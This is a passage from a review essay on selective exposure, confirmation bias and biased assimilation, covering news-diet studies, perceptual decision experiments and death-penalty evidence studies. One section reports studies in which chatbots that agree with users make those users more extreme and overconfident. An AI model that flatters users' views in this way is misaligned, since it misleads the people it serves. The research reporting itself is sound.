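| Dissonance | Stronger preference with high commitment, lasting values or low confidence | Preference for opposing articles when they are useful; effects of certainty after decisions about gains |
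| Expected quality | Effects of limits; preference for opposing articles when they are useful, if people count usefulness as quality | Stronger preference among less confident people |
| Positive testing | One-sided questions about a hypothesis | Effects of commitment and values; choices between articles whose side is already clear |
| Pleasure | Choice of good news when nothing else is at stake | Choice of depressing articles that agree; interest in useful opposing articles |
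| Validation and belonging | Stronger preference with low confidence or after exclusion | Effects of usefulness and of the number of articles on offer |

The effect of article quality is harder to explain. Hart and colleagues attribute the lack of any preference among poor articles to defensiveness. But in Fischer's account, people prefer agreeing articles because they assume those articles are better. This seems to predict that telling people that experts wrote both sides would weaken the preference, because they would have less reason to assume a difference in quality. People might still think that the experts on their own side are better, but few experiments have asked them.

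People may also differ in their reasons. In the lottery experiment, a model in which only accuracy mattered gave the best predictions for 46% of participants. For the others, models that gave some weight to good news did better, and for 11% the best model ignored accuracy. A moderate average preference for agreement could likewise come from a minority who strongly avoid opposing views and a majority who hardly care, which the group average alone would not show.

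## How much do people avoid opposing views in daily life?

In most experiments on selective exposure, people who enjoy agreement will make the same choice as people who dislike disagreement, but the two groups may behave differently at home. When an opposing argument comes up on the evening news, those who enjoy agreement will probably listen, while those who dislike disagreement will change the channel.

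### Seeking agreement or avoiding disagreement

The Senate's televised Watergate hearings in 1973 were a good natural test of avoidance, because the news was bad for one side and hard to escape. *Decline and Fall at the White House* (1977), by McLeod, Brown and colleagues, cites surveys in which people who had voted for George McGovern in 1972 were more likely than Richard Nixon's voters to watch the hearings, pay attention to them and discuss Watergate. That comparison can't show whether McGovern's voters sought out the news or Nixon's avoided it. A 1984 study by Paul Sweeney and Kathy Gruber also included undecided voters. Nixon's supporters reported less interest and attention than the undecided, and McGovern's supporters reported more, so both seem to have happened.

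Undecided voters usually follow politics less than committed ones, which makes the low attention of Nixon's supporters more striking. But attention was self-reported, and a Nixon voter who considered the scandal trivial could have ignored it without any discomfort.

In *Echo chambers online?*, Garrett (2009) studied whether people seek support for their views separately from whether they avoid opposition. He recruited 727 readers of two partisan websites, the left-wing AlterNet and the right-wing WorldNetDaily. Each picked a topic, such as gay marriage, and saw the headline, source and a short excerpt for five current news stories. They ticked as many as they wanted to read, then rated from 2 to 10 how much they expected each story to support their view and, separately, how much they expected it to oppose their view. They then had 15 minutes to read.

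People were clearly more likely to choose stories they expected to support their views. They were slightly less likely to choose stories they expected to oppose their views, but that difference could be due to chance. In Garrett's statistical model, a reader who has a 50% chance of choosing a story with the least expected support has an 88% chance of choosing one with the most. Going from the least to the most expected opposition lowers her chance from 50% to 38%.

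Readers did not abandon stories that turned out to oppose their views. They spent about 9% longer on a story for each extra point of opposition they reported finding, and only 2% longer for each point of support. They gave these ratings after reading, so perhaps those who read for longer noticed more counterarguments. But if so, they should also have noticed more supporting arguments, and the link with support was much weaker. Readers may also have been looking for flaws, so the extra time doesn't mean they were open to persuasion.

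Three-fifths of the volunteers called themselves strong partisans, about three times the national share, and all of them read a partisan site. They still hardly avoided opposing stories, so most people probably avoid them even less. But half of the volunteers did not finish the study, and people who sign up for research on news may be more curious than most.

### Giving up money

Frimer, Skitka and Motyl, in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure* (2017), seem to have found much stronger avoidance. They let 202 Americans choose between reading eight statements against their own view of same-sex marriage, to enter a draw for $10, and reading eight statements that supported it, to enter a draw for $7. The supporting statements and smaller prize were chosen by 63%, and by 62% of 245 people in a replication. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage made this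 choice about equally often.

Participants gave up less than it sounds. They didn't know their odds of winning, but if one of the 202 was to win, the extra $3 was worth about a cent and a half to each of them. The share who chose their own side also wasn't unusually high, since Hart and colleagues' average for political issues implies that about 70% of people would choose the agreeing article if both were free. As Frimer and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment had no neutral statements, so participants may have given up the chance at more money to enjoy agreement rather than to avoid opposing views.

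Their later studies are more useful here because people gave separate ratings of their interest in hearing from each side, from −100 (very uninterested) to 100 (very interested). The table shows some of the ratings from a study of seven American controversies and a simple average over all 14 groups.

| Group | Interest in own side | Interest in other side |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump's supporters | 65 | 20 |
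| Donald Trump's opponents | 21 | −29 |
| People who accept human-caused climate change | 43 | −3 |
| Opponents of abortion | 29 | −3 |
| Supporters of abortion rights | 8 | −21 |
| Average of all 14 groups | 25 | −8 |

On average, people were keen to hear from their own side and only slightly unwilling to hear from the other. The difference between their ratings of interest in the two sides is a poor measure of avoidance. For example, Trump's supporters had the largest difference of any group relative to the spread of their answers (*d* = 0.77), and Frimer and colleagues describe them as the most motivated to avoid opposing views, but they were also more interested in hearing from their opponents than any other group was.

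People were more averse to hearing opposing views about elections. Before the 2016 campaign, people who had voted for Mitt Romney in 2012 rated hearing from Bernie Sanders supporters at −42, and Barack Obama's voters rated hearing from Marco Rubio supporters at −25. Both ratings were lower than the −20 for taking out the trash.

In Canada, Frimer and colleagues could use undecided voters as a baseline, as Sweeney and Gruber had done. Voters for the left-wing New Democrats were more interested than undecided voters in hearing from their own side (*d* = 0.74) and less interested in hearing from Conservatives (−0.65). Conservatives were also more interested in hearing from their own side (0.71), but not reliably less interested in hearing from New Democrats (−0.22). The sample included only 28 Conservatives, too few to rule out that they avoided the other side as strongly as New Democrats did.

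Much of the disagreement between Garrett's results and these comes from differences in what people could choose. Garrett's readers could tick all five stories, and a typical news story contains some arguments from each side. In the money experiment, participants had to take eight statements from one side and give up the other eight. Participants in the rating studies answered questions about listening to a person, which might mean having an argument. Garrett expected that people with only two sources to choose from would prefer one that nearly always agreed with them to one that nearly always disagreed. Differences in method can't explain all of it, though, since the Canadian and Watergate studies both found some avoidance using a suitable baseline.

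Forced-choice experiments also leave out neutral articles, which people read most. When Zillich and Guenther let students search the web for information about self-driving cars, the students spent an average of 137 seconds on neutral articles, 42 on critical ones and 11 on favourable ones. Zillich and Guenther suggest that experiments without neutral articles may exaggerate how selective people are.

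### What people actually see

Experiments show what people prefer when researchers give them a choice. Records of browsing and viewing show what people read and watch in daily life, but those choices reflect habit, availability and the influence of friends as well as preference. *Gaffe Appeal*, a report on a field experiment about election messages, attributes some of the "notably mixed" evidence on selective exposure to this trade-off.

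Most Americans' online news is less one-sided than popular accounts of echo chambers imply. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise et al., 2022) used records from 2016 to 2019 to estimate that about 4% of Americans had a heavily partisan news diet online, compared with 17% through television. Television viewers were several times more likely than online readers to keep the same partisan diet from one month to the next. The political scientist David Broockman, quoted by PolitiFact, says partisan media is powerful partly because "its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

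Facebook users see a lot of content from sources that share their politics, but most also see other content. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all US adults who logged in at least once a month, about 231 million people. In the summer of 2020, the median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

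"Like-minded" describes the source of a post, not its content. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics and gave a page the average score of its audience, so a fishing page popular with conservatives could count as like-minded for a conservative. For the median user, only 6.9% of content was about politics and 6.7% was news. The data are better evidence of whom people meet on Facebook than of the arguments they read there.

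In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), three Facebook researchers, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, tried to separate the effects of users' friends, Facebook's ranking of posts and users' own clicks. They studied users who stated their politics on their profiles. For liberals, about 45% of news shared by random users would have come from the other side, compared with only 24% of the news their friends shared. For conservatives the figures were 40% and 35%. Facebook's ranking then made opposing stories less likely to appear than agreeing ones, by about 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives. Among the stories that did appear, liberals were 6% less likely to click on opposing ones than on agreeing ones, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

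Friends therefore mattered far more than ranking or clicking for liberals, while for conservatives clicking mattered more than ranking. But these figures don't fully separate the effects of users' choices from those of the ranking system, because people choose their friends, though mostly not for their politics, and the ranking system learns from what they have clicked on before. The figures also cover only users who state their politics on their profiles, who are a small and unusual minority.

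Search engines allow a cleaner comparison between what people are shown and what they visit. Robertson and colleagues recorded both for volunteers during two American election seasons (*Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, 2023). Democrats and Republicans saw fairly similar results but differed more in the news sites they visited. This difference seems to come from users' choices rather than Google's ranking, although people may visit a favourite site just out of habit.

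Partisans also share many sources. Repetto cites a social media analysis that found a 51% overlap between the accounts that liberals and conservatives followed. Conservatives followed left-leaning accounts more often than liberals followed right-leaning ones, perhaps because many large news organisations lean left.

### Changing the media diet

If one-sided sources keep people from changing their opinions, giving people different sources should change those opinions. Nyhan and colleagues tested this with 23,377 consenting Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed for a randomly chosen group, so these posts made up 36.2% of what that group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

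The change had no measurable effect on any of the eight planned measures, including dislike of the other party, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and an effect of 0.12 would be small.

That doesn't show that hearing the other side has no effect, because users heard only a little more from it. Sources with no clear leaning filled most of the space. People could also find agreeable material elsewhere, and three months around a presidential election is a hard time to change anyone's politics. (Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, but the academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication.)

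Users in the treatment group were more likely to like, share or otherwise engage with each like-minded post they saw. This looks like a search for agreement, and users may have valued such posts more once they became scarce. But the posts that remained may simply have been the most engaging, because a post that Facebook expects to be very popular can stay near the top even after a penalty.

Broockman and Joshua Kalla made a much bigger change to what people watched. They recruited roughly 800 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, who averaged 14 hours of it a week (CJR, 2022). About 92% identified as Republicans, and all of them watched less than half an hour a month of CNN, a channel whose audience leans left. In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead and quizzed them on what it had broadcast. These viewers watched nearly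 six hours of CNN a week.

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) report on Fox viewers who were paid to watch opposing news. After a month, these viewers were about five percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that people suffer from long COVID, six points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better, and seven points more likely to support voting by mail. Many of these effects faded once the payments stopped and the viewers went back to Fox. Broockman and Kalla interpret the results as showing that people learn from opposing news and become more moderate.

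According to Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla attribute these changes to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which channels choose which facts to report based on whether those facts help their side. A loyal viewer therefore misses facts as well as arguments, and may not know there is opposing information to avoid.

The two experiments are fairly consistent, given that the Fox viewers got about 24 hours of political news from the other side, while the Facebook users got a modest increase in posts that were mostly not about politics. Still, the CNN result comes from a few hundred people and one unusual month. Truth or Fiction notes that Broockman and Kalla did not tell the paid viewers to stop watching Fox, and that the study didn't cover what they read online.

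Most people would want to be paid to watch six hours a week of any programme they hadn't chosen, so the $15 an hour doesn't measure aversion to CNN alone. Measuring that aversion would require a third group, paid to watch something neutral, to see whether its members would accept less.

### Getting the answer one asks for

Search engines and chatbots can give people information that fits their beliefs even when the person isn't trying to avoid opposing views and the system isn't designed to filter them out. Someone who thinks coffee is healthy might search for "caffeine benefits", and a good search engine will return a list of benefits.

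*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants. People's beliefs predicted the slant of the search terms they wrote. When the researchers assigned search terms at random, people who looked up the benefits of caffeine came away with a better opinion of it than those who looked up its risks, so the wording itself affected belief. The pattern also appeared with AI chatbots. When the researchers changed the search tool to return broader results for narrow queries, people changed their beliefs more.

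Those people read the broader results when they got them, which suggests they had no strong wish to avoid the other side. Few participants said they had been trying to confirm what they believed. Positive testing explains these findings better than dissonance does. Zillich and Guenther's students mostly used neutral terms, perhaps because people without a firm belief have no particular answer to look for.

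Searching through a chatbot seems to make people favor views they already hold more than ordinary web search does. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao had people research controversial topics with either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot that ran searches for them. Those using the chatbot asked more one-sided questions, and the bias grew when the researchers had the chatbot support the user's opinion. A full question reveals more of what the user thinks than two or three keywords do, which makes it easier for the system to produce an answer that matches the user's view.

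In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025), people discussed political topics with chatbots instructed to agree or disagree with them. Short conversations with the agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeing ones had the opposite effect. People considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones biased. Attitudes changed mainly because of the one-sided facts the chatbots presented, whereas people's enjoyment depended mainly on how much the chatbots validated them. Chatbots without such instructions may agree less consistently.

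People who can't tell that an agreeable source is biased will choose it because it seems fair. They can therefore end up with one-sided information without feeling any discomfort.

### Is dissonance the reason?

Records of clicks and viewing hours can show how one-sided a person's news is, but not why he chose it. A man who watches only Fox may find CNN upsetting, but he may also distrust it, like the presenters on Fox, or have left the television on the same channel for years. An experiment that changes what he watches can show the effect on his opinions, but not whether he originally chose Fox to relieve dissonance.

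Frimer and colleagues asked 236 Americans what it would be like to hear somebody defend or attack same-sex marriage. People expected that listening to an opponent would take more effort and make them angrier, and that it might cause a fight or harm the relationship. These expectations statistically accounted for part of their lower interest in hearing opponents. But the dissonance scale also counted not expecting to feel happy or relaxed, which is closer to a lack of enjoyment than to dissonance. Participants answered it just after saying how interested they were, so they may have been justifying that answer. The questions about discomfort and those about relationships also did not form two distinct groups, so it is hard to say which concern mattered more.

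Some of their other results fit dissonance theory less well. People preferred to hear from those who shared their taste in soft drinks, seasons and airplane seats, though opposing views on such matters probably cause little inner conflict. People also preferred to hear from their own side about as strongly for an election more than a year away (*d* = 0.77 for Obama's voters and 0.74 for Romney's) as for one in which they had already voted (0.65 and 0.95). Festinger's 1964 account would predict a clear increase after the vote. His defenders can reply that most of these people had committed to a party long before, so they were not undecided in either election.

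People may also stop reading simply because they are tired of a topic. In *Avoid or verify?*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed social media users about health information that conflicted with what they believed. Those who experienced more conflict felt more tired of such information, and those who felt more tired avoided it more. In follow-up experiments with imagined situations, people were more inclined to check conflicting information when it was both relevant to them and credible. Le and colleagues interpret these findings using dissonance theory, but some people who skip contradictory health posts may just be tired of the subject.

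## Does making a choice change how later evidence is weighed?

People can't choose all the evidence that reaches them, but they can still be biased in how much weight they give each piece. A juror hears both lawyers, and a car owner may have to listen to a friend complain about the model she bought. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this bias using moving dots and strings of numbers, because hardly anyone cares what the right answers are. If making a choice changes how people weigh later evidence even in these tasks, the change probably doesn't depend on their values or their reputation.

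### A choice halfway through

Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence*, showed people a cloud of dots for three-quarters of a second. Some dots drifted in one direction and the rest jumped about at random. On two-thirds of the trials, people then said whether the drift was clockwise or anticlockwise of a line on the screen. On the others they simply pressed a button. They then usually saw a second cloud, whose direction was almost independent of the first, and estimated the average direction of the two. (Half of the trials with a choice ended before the second cloud.)

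The two clouds should count equally towards the average, whatever the person chose. Talluri and colleagues modelled each estimate as

estimate = *w*₁ × first direction + *w*₂ × second direction + noise

and calculated the weights separately for trials where the second cloud agreed with the choice and trials where it disagreed. Someone who averaged perfectly would have weights of 0.5 throughout.

Suppose the first cloud drifts 10° clockwise, and a woman correctly chooses "clockwise". She gives the first cloud a weight (*w*₁) of 0.5. She gives the second a weight (*w*₂) of 0.6 when it agrees with her choice and 0.4 when it doesn't. If the second cloud drifts 20° clockwise, she answers 5 + 12 = 17°, when the true average is 15°. If it drifts 20° anticlockwise, she answers 5 − 8 = −3°, when the true average is −5°. Both answers are 2° too far towards her choice. But she would give the same two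 answers if she weighed the clouds equally and then shifted every estimate by 2° in the direction she had chosen. The two explanations can be distinguished when the second cloud drifts by less than 20°, because the error from unequal weights would then be smaller than 2°, while the error from a fixed shift would still be 2°.

| Second cloud (clockwise is positive) | True average | Unequal weights | Equal weights and a 2° shift |
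|---|---|---|---|
| +20° | 15° | 17° | 17° |
| +10° | 10° | 11° | 12° |
| −10° | 0° | 1° | 2° |
| −20° | −5° | −3° | −3° |

If she gives the second cloud more weight when it agrees with her choice, the difference between 10° and 20° changes her estimate by 6° when the cloud agrees and by 4° when it disagrees. If her choice only shifts her estimate by a fixed amount, the same difference changes it by 5° in both cases.

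Participants' estimates were more sensitive to the second cloud when it agreed with their choice, so a shift alone can't explain the bias, though some participants may also have shown a shift. The bias followed their choices more closely than it followed the first cloud's true direction.

This analysis includes only ten of the 16 people recruited, because two didn't finish and four gave estimates that hardly tracked the dots. Each of the ten did thousands of trials, so the study measures their bias fairly precisely but is weaker evidence of how common it is. Talluri and colleagues found the same pattern in older data from 21 people, who judged whether eight numbers averaged more or less than 50, then saw eight more and estimated the average of all sixteen.

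### Choosing compared with pressing a button

The 2018 analysis left out the trials without a choice, so it doesn't show how people would have weighed the second cloud if they hadn't chosen. *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information* (Bronfman, 2015), the source of the number experiment, addressed this question. After making a choice, people were less sensitive to new numbers in general. In a second experiment, which used simple perceptual evidence, choosing made people less likely to revise their decisions.

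Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021), in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, confirmed the loss of sensitivity with the dots and in 20 of the people who had averaged numbers. People gave more weight to the first stream of evidence than to the second after making a choice, but more to the second after only pressing a button. The two weights had about the same total in both conditions, as if people had a fixed amount of attention to divide. This may be why their estimates tracked the true average about equally well in both conditions, although Bronfman had reported that choosing made estimates of the numbers worse.

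The overall loss of sensitivity after a choice may have a harmless cause, since judging the first eight numbers makes people think harder about them and probably remember them better. That wouldn't explain why people discount opposing evidence in particular. But the people whose overall sensitivity dropped most also tended to favour agreeing evidence most, which suggests that the two effects have a common cause.

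### Confidence and opposing evidence

Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, tested whether people discount opposing evidence more when they feel sure. In three studies of 28, 23 and 25 people, participants judged whether dots were moving left or right, rated their confidence, saw a second sample and decided again. The dots always moved the same way in both samples, so anyone who had been wrong at first had good reason to switch.

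To separate confidence from accuracy, the team increased the share of dots moving in each direction. This made people slightly more confident (*d* = 0.21) but no more accurate. In the first study, the people whose confidence rose most also showed the largest drop in how often they changed their minds (*r* = −0.69).

A person can stick with a confident choice without being biased. Her decision can be modelled as a running tally that rises with each sign of rightward motion and falls with each sign of leftward motion, until she answers at +100 or −100. If she has just seen strong evidence for "right", she should start the second sample above zero, say at +40, because the earlier evidence still counts. It would be a bias if she also subtracted too little for each new sign of leftward motion. A change in the starting point and a change in how new evidence is counted predict different response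 times. The model that best fitted the second study included both, and the effect on how people counted new evidence was larger.

In the third study, the team recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. After a confident choice, the signals tracked agreeing motion well but opposing motion hardly at all. A weakness of all three studies is that opposing evidence always followed a mistake. Whatever caused the mistake, such as a tendency to see leftward motion, might also have affected how the person saw the second sample. Talluri and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing the second direction independently of the first.

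The recordings also don't show whether the brain fails to register opposing evidence or registers it without using it. In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) concluded that the brain does register it. Thirty people watched twelve small discs appear one after another and estimated the centre of the range they came from. After the sixth disc, they either judged whether the centre was to the left or right of a line, or saw a cue to the answer that was right 75% of the time. Their brain signals contained about as much information about discs that disagreed with the choice or cue as about discs that agreed, but less of the information about the disagreeing discs influenced the final estimate.

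The statistical evidence that the signals contained equal information about supporting and opposing discs was weak on trials with a choice, but any difference tended to favor the opposing discs. Park and colleagues argue that people might learn to correct the bias, since the information they neglect is still available to them.

Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength*, asked people to reconsider earlier judgements after learning what someone else thought. When the other person disagreed, participants made too little use of how strong that person's opinion was, even though a firm objection is a better reason to change one's mind than a hesitant one. Tali Sharot, who led the study, says in *Scientists find brain mechanism which could underpin confirmation bias* (City St George's, 2019) that this tendency can polarise people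 and help to maintain false beliefs. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only how people revise individual judgements and did not measure polarisation in society.

### Looking again at what one chose

In these experiments, the researchers decided what people saw, but Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues let people decide for themselves in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022). Participants judged which of two patches contained more dots, rated their confidence, and then had four seconds to look at the patches again, one at a time, before making a final choice. The 28 people in the first experiment looked longer at the patch they had chosen, especially when they were confident. The more their viewing time favoured that patch, the less likely they were to change their minds. The results were the same in a second experiment, which tracked the eyes of 18 people.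 The average extra viewing time was about 1.4 times its standard deviation across people in the first experiment and 0.8 times in the second.

These effects are large, but looking at the chosen patch isn't quite the same as seeking support for the choice. The patch might have fewer dots than the person remembered, and the only way to find out which patch has more is to look at both. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* cites Kurt Carlson and Abhijit Guha's distinction between search that focuses on the leading option and search that supports it. Kaanders and colleagues clearly found the first, though they kept the chosen patch highlighted on the screen, which may have drawn people's eyes to it.

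In another part of the second experiment, the researchers set the viewing times, and on two-thirds of the trials they showed one patch for three times as long as the other. The extra time had no effect on the final choice. Kaanders and colleagues conclude that looking reinforces a choice only when people control where they look. A simpler explanation is that people who already intend to keep their choice look at it more, so the looking reflects their opinion without changing it. The team argues against a version of this explanation, saying that viewing time predicted confidence in the final choice only in the first experiment. But they also report a clear link in the second experiment (*p* < 0.001).

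### Favouring the option that is merely ahead

All of these experiments examine what happens after a choice. Since the 1990s, J. Edward Russo and others have found that people also distort information before they choose, in favour of whichever option they prefer at the time. *Preference-driven biases*, which Russo co-wrote, shows how to measure this. Participants read reviews of a product one by one, and after each they rated how favourable it was, from −50 to 50, and moved a slider to show whether they were leaning towards buying. Suppose an impartial reader would rate a review at +20. If someone leaning towards buying rates it +24, and someone leaning against rates it +16, each has distorted it by 4 points towards their own leaning.

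The average distortion before the decision was 3.9 points among 88 students judging a camera and a hotel, and 3.7 among 36 students judging products from light bulbs to laptops. In both studies, each extra star on a review was assumed to be worth the same amount. In the third study, the impartial ratings came instead from 50 separate readers. The 60 participants in that study chose five reviews of a laptop before deciding whether to buy it and three more afterwards.

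| Laptop study | Before deciding | After deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews chosen from favourable sources, by people for buying | 38% | 57% |
| Reviews chosen from favourable sources, by people against buying | 36% | 30% |
| Average distortion of the reviews they read | 6.1 points | 3.9 points |

The first two rows fit Festinger's claim that bias begins with the decision, but the last row contradicts it. The distortion was, if anything, larger before the decision, though the difference could easily be due to chance. *Preference-driven biases* suggests that people notice when they pick only favourable reviews and avoid doing so because it could lead to a bad choice, but don't notice when they read a review too generously. Participants considered both habits undesirable.

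A defender of Festinger could say that moving the slider was already a small decision. The researchers left the slider unnumbered so that people would feel less committed, but asking about their leaning after every review may still have committed them a little. If every leaning counts as a decision, though, hardly any impartial phase is left, and Festinger's claim about that phase becomes almost impossible to test.

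### Is discomfort necessary?

None of these studies measured discomfort or tried to change it, so they can't rule it out as a cause. Still, several of the results are easier to explain without it. A slight leaning towards a laptop is easy to change, so on Festinger's theory a bad review should change the leaning, with little dissonance and little need to distort the review.

The effect of the cue in the experiment by Park and colleagues is also hard to explain by dissonance. People who saw the cue had made no choice to defend, yet they gave less weight to discs that disagreed with it. The bias was stronger after a choice. Discomfort could explain that difference, but so could people trusting their own judgement more than a cue they know is wrong a quarter of the time.

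Dissonance theory could predict either more or less bias when people are confident in a choice. Festinger expected close decisions, which people are usually less confident about, to produce the most dissonance. But opposing evidence also clashes more with a firm belief than with a guess. Rollwage and colleagues found the strongest bias when people were confident.

Talluri and colleagues also measured the pupils of the ten people who watched the dots, because pupils widen with arousal. Their pupils widened more when the second cloud agreed with their choice than when it disagreed, the opposite of what would be expected if opposing evidence upset people. Ten people are too few to settle the question, and pupils respond to mental effort as well as to emotion.

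Talluri and colleagues proposed in 2018 that making a choice directs attention, much as a hint about where to look does. In their account, brain areas that track the decision may influence how other areas process new evidence, giving more weight to evidence that agrees with the choice. People could then show the bias without wanting to protect their choice. A leaning or an outside cue might have a similar effect, and that possibility fits the results better than an explanation that starts with commitment to the choice.

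The same process may not explain what people do after buying a car. Rollwage and colleagues chose a task with little emotional content to keep other motives out, and they expect such motives to add to the bias in real decisions. The effect may also be brief. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, it was clear only for the first two discs after the choice or cue, a span of about a third of a second. A longer-lasting process would be needed to explain why an owner still dismisses criticism of her car six months later.

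## Is evidence on contested questions judged by whether it agrees with us?

Someone who reads both sides of an argument can still judge them unequally. Psychologists use the term biased assimilation for rating evidence as stronger when it supports one's view and weaker when it opposes it. In the moving-dot experiments, people briefly showed this bias on a question they didn't care about. On subjects such as the death penalty, the bias is large and easy to reproduce. Its cause is still disputed, and it polarizes people less than psychologists once thought.

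### Two studies of the death penalty

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 students at Stanford University and chose 48 with strong and consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't.

One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Half of the students read that the first comparison showed a deterrent effect and the second did not, and the other half read the reverse. A general preference for one method therefore couldn't explain a difference between supporters and opponents.

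Students saw a card with a study's result and rated on a scale from −8 to 8 how much it had changed their views. They then read the study's details, along with critics' objections and the researchers' replies. They rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in writing, and again rated how much their views had changed. They then repeated these steps for the other study.

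| Average rating (−8 to 8) | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing the first was | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing the second was | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support after both | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Both groups preferred the study that agreed with them. Opponents were unimpressed by both studies, but they were much harsher about the one that found deterrence. Both groups also said the mixed evidence had strengthened their original opinion, an effect psychologists call attitude polarisation.

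After seeing only the result cards, opponents of the death penalty said the study that found deterrence had moved them 0.4 points towards it, and supporters said the other study had moved them 0.7 points away from it. Only after reading the details and criticisms did each group say that the unwelcome study had strengthened its original view. Students seem to have accepted a bare result to some extent, and then used the details to argue themselves out of it.

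### Did anyone become more extreme?

The polarisation result depends on students knowing how their own opinions had changed. Graham and Coppock (2021) studied survey questions that ask people about such changes, which are common in opinion polls. In a 2017 poll, 29% of Alabama voters said that a scandal had made them more likely to support Roy Moore, a candidate for the Senate. Some analysts thought these voters just wanted to say that they supported him anyway. A student who opposes the death penalty may likewise report a shift against it when she means that she still opposes it.

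Later researchers compared people's attitudes before and after they read the evidence. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies. They found polarisation when people reported their own change, but not when they measured attitudes before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarisation happens but is uncommon. They distinguished between people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who start out neutral and form a moderate opinion, which is hardly a sign of bias.

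The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018), 686 people recruited online read two reports on the death penalty, adapted from the 1979 materials. The researchers randomly decided whether the reports found that the death penalty deterred crime, found that it increased crime, or were inconclusive.

One of the six groups read one report for deterrence and one against, as in 1979. When Guess and Coppock analysed that group's answers the way the 1979 study had, they got the same results, including the reported polarisation. Supporters rated the quality of the study for deterrence 3.2 points higher than that of the study against, and opponents rated it 2.8 points lower.

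The comparison between groups, however, showed that reading two reports that found deterrence, instead of two that found the opposite, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents. It raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents (as corrected in the article's *Errata*). The estimates for opponents' support were too imprecise to rule out zero change, but neither group's views shifted in the direction opposite to the evidence.

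Compared with two inconclusive reports, mixed evidence raised belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points in both groups. If it had polarised people, it should have pushed the groups apart. So people can rate a study as poor and still take some account of it.

Guess and Coppock ran similar experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. The first involved 2,122 Americans shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando in 2016, and the second involved 1,169 people who watched videos. Opponents of a higher minimum wage named a wage about 60 cents higher after watching two videos in favour of an increase. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. A few people could still have moved the other way without this showing in the averages, and reading a report alone is calmer than arguing with an opponent.

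### Looking harder at unwelcome arguments

Lord and colleagues suggested that people accept evidence that fits their beliefs at face value and examine conflicting evidence critically. Edwards and Smith (1996) proposed the steps by which this happens in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*. In their account, an argument automatically brings to mind some of what a person already believes. She searches her memory for reasons to reject the argument only if it conflicts with those beliefs, and the reasons she finds lower her opinion of it.

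They tested the account with 54 students and short arguments about seven issues. One argument for abolishing the death penalty was that innocent people might be sentenced to death, and one against abolition was that an executed murderer can't commit another crime. Students had to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the reason given, not whether it was true. On five of the issues, they spent longer reading arguments they disagreed with and judged them to be roughly half as strong as arguments they agreed with. When students listed their thoughts about a conclusion they disagreed with, most of those thoughts were objections.

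Edwards and Smith found that people had more thoughts about unwelcome conclusions than about welcome ones, though the difference was statistically reliable for only three of the seven issues. This helps to rule out a simpler explanation, that people usually know more arguments for their own side, so those arguments might come to mind whatever they read. If that were the whole explanation, people should have had about as many thoughts about each conclusion.

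Taber and Lodge (2006) thought earlier experiments had used material too dull to provoke anyone, so in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* they gave 262 students at Stony Brook University arguments about gun control and affirmative action taken from real campaign groups and parties. They told the students to be fair and put their feelings aside. The students still rated arguments they agreed with as stronger, though those with weak opinions or little political knowledge showed hardly any consistent bias. Knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions spent four to seven seconds longer on opposing arguments, an increase of 25% to 50%.

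Taber and Lodge also found polarisation when they measured attitudes before and after students rated arguments. Among the most knowledgeable third who rated arguments about affirmative action, two students whose attitudes had been 10 points apart on a 100-point scale were, on average, nearly 13 points apart afterwards. This is better evidence than the students' own reports in 1979, but the study had no group that thought about the issue without reading the arguments, and Kuhn and Lao had already suggested that simply thinking about a topic may be what changes attitudes. Most subgroups also had only about 40 students.

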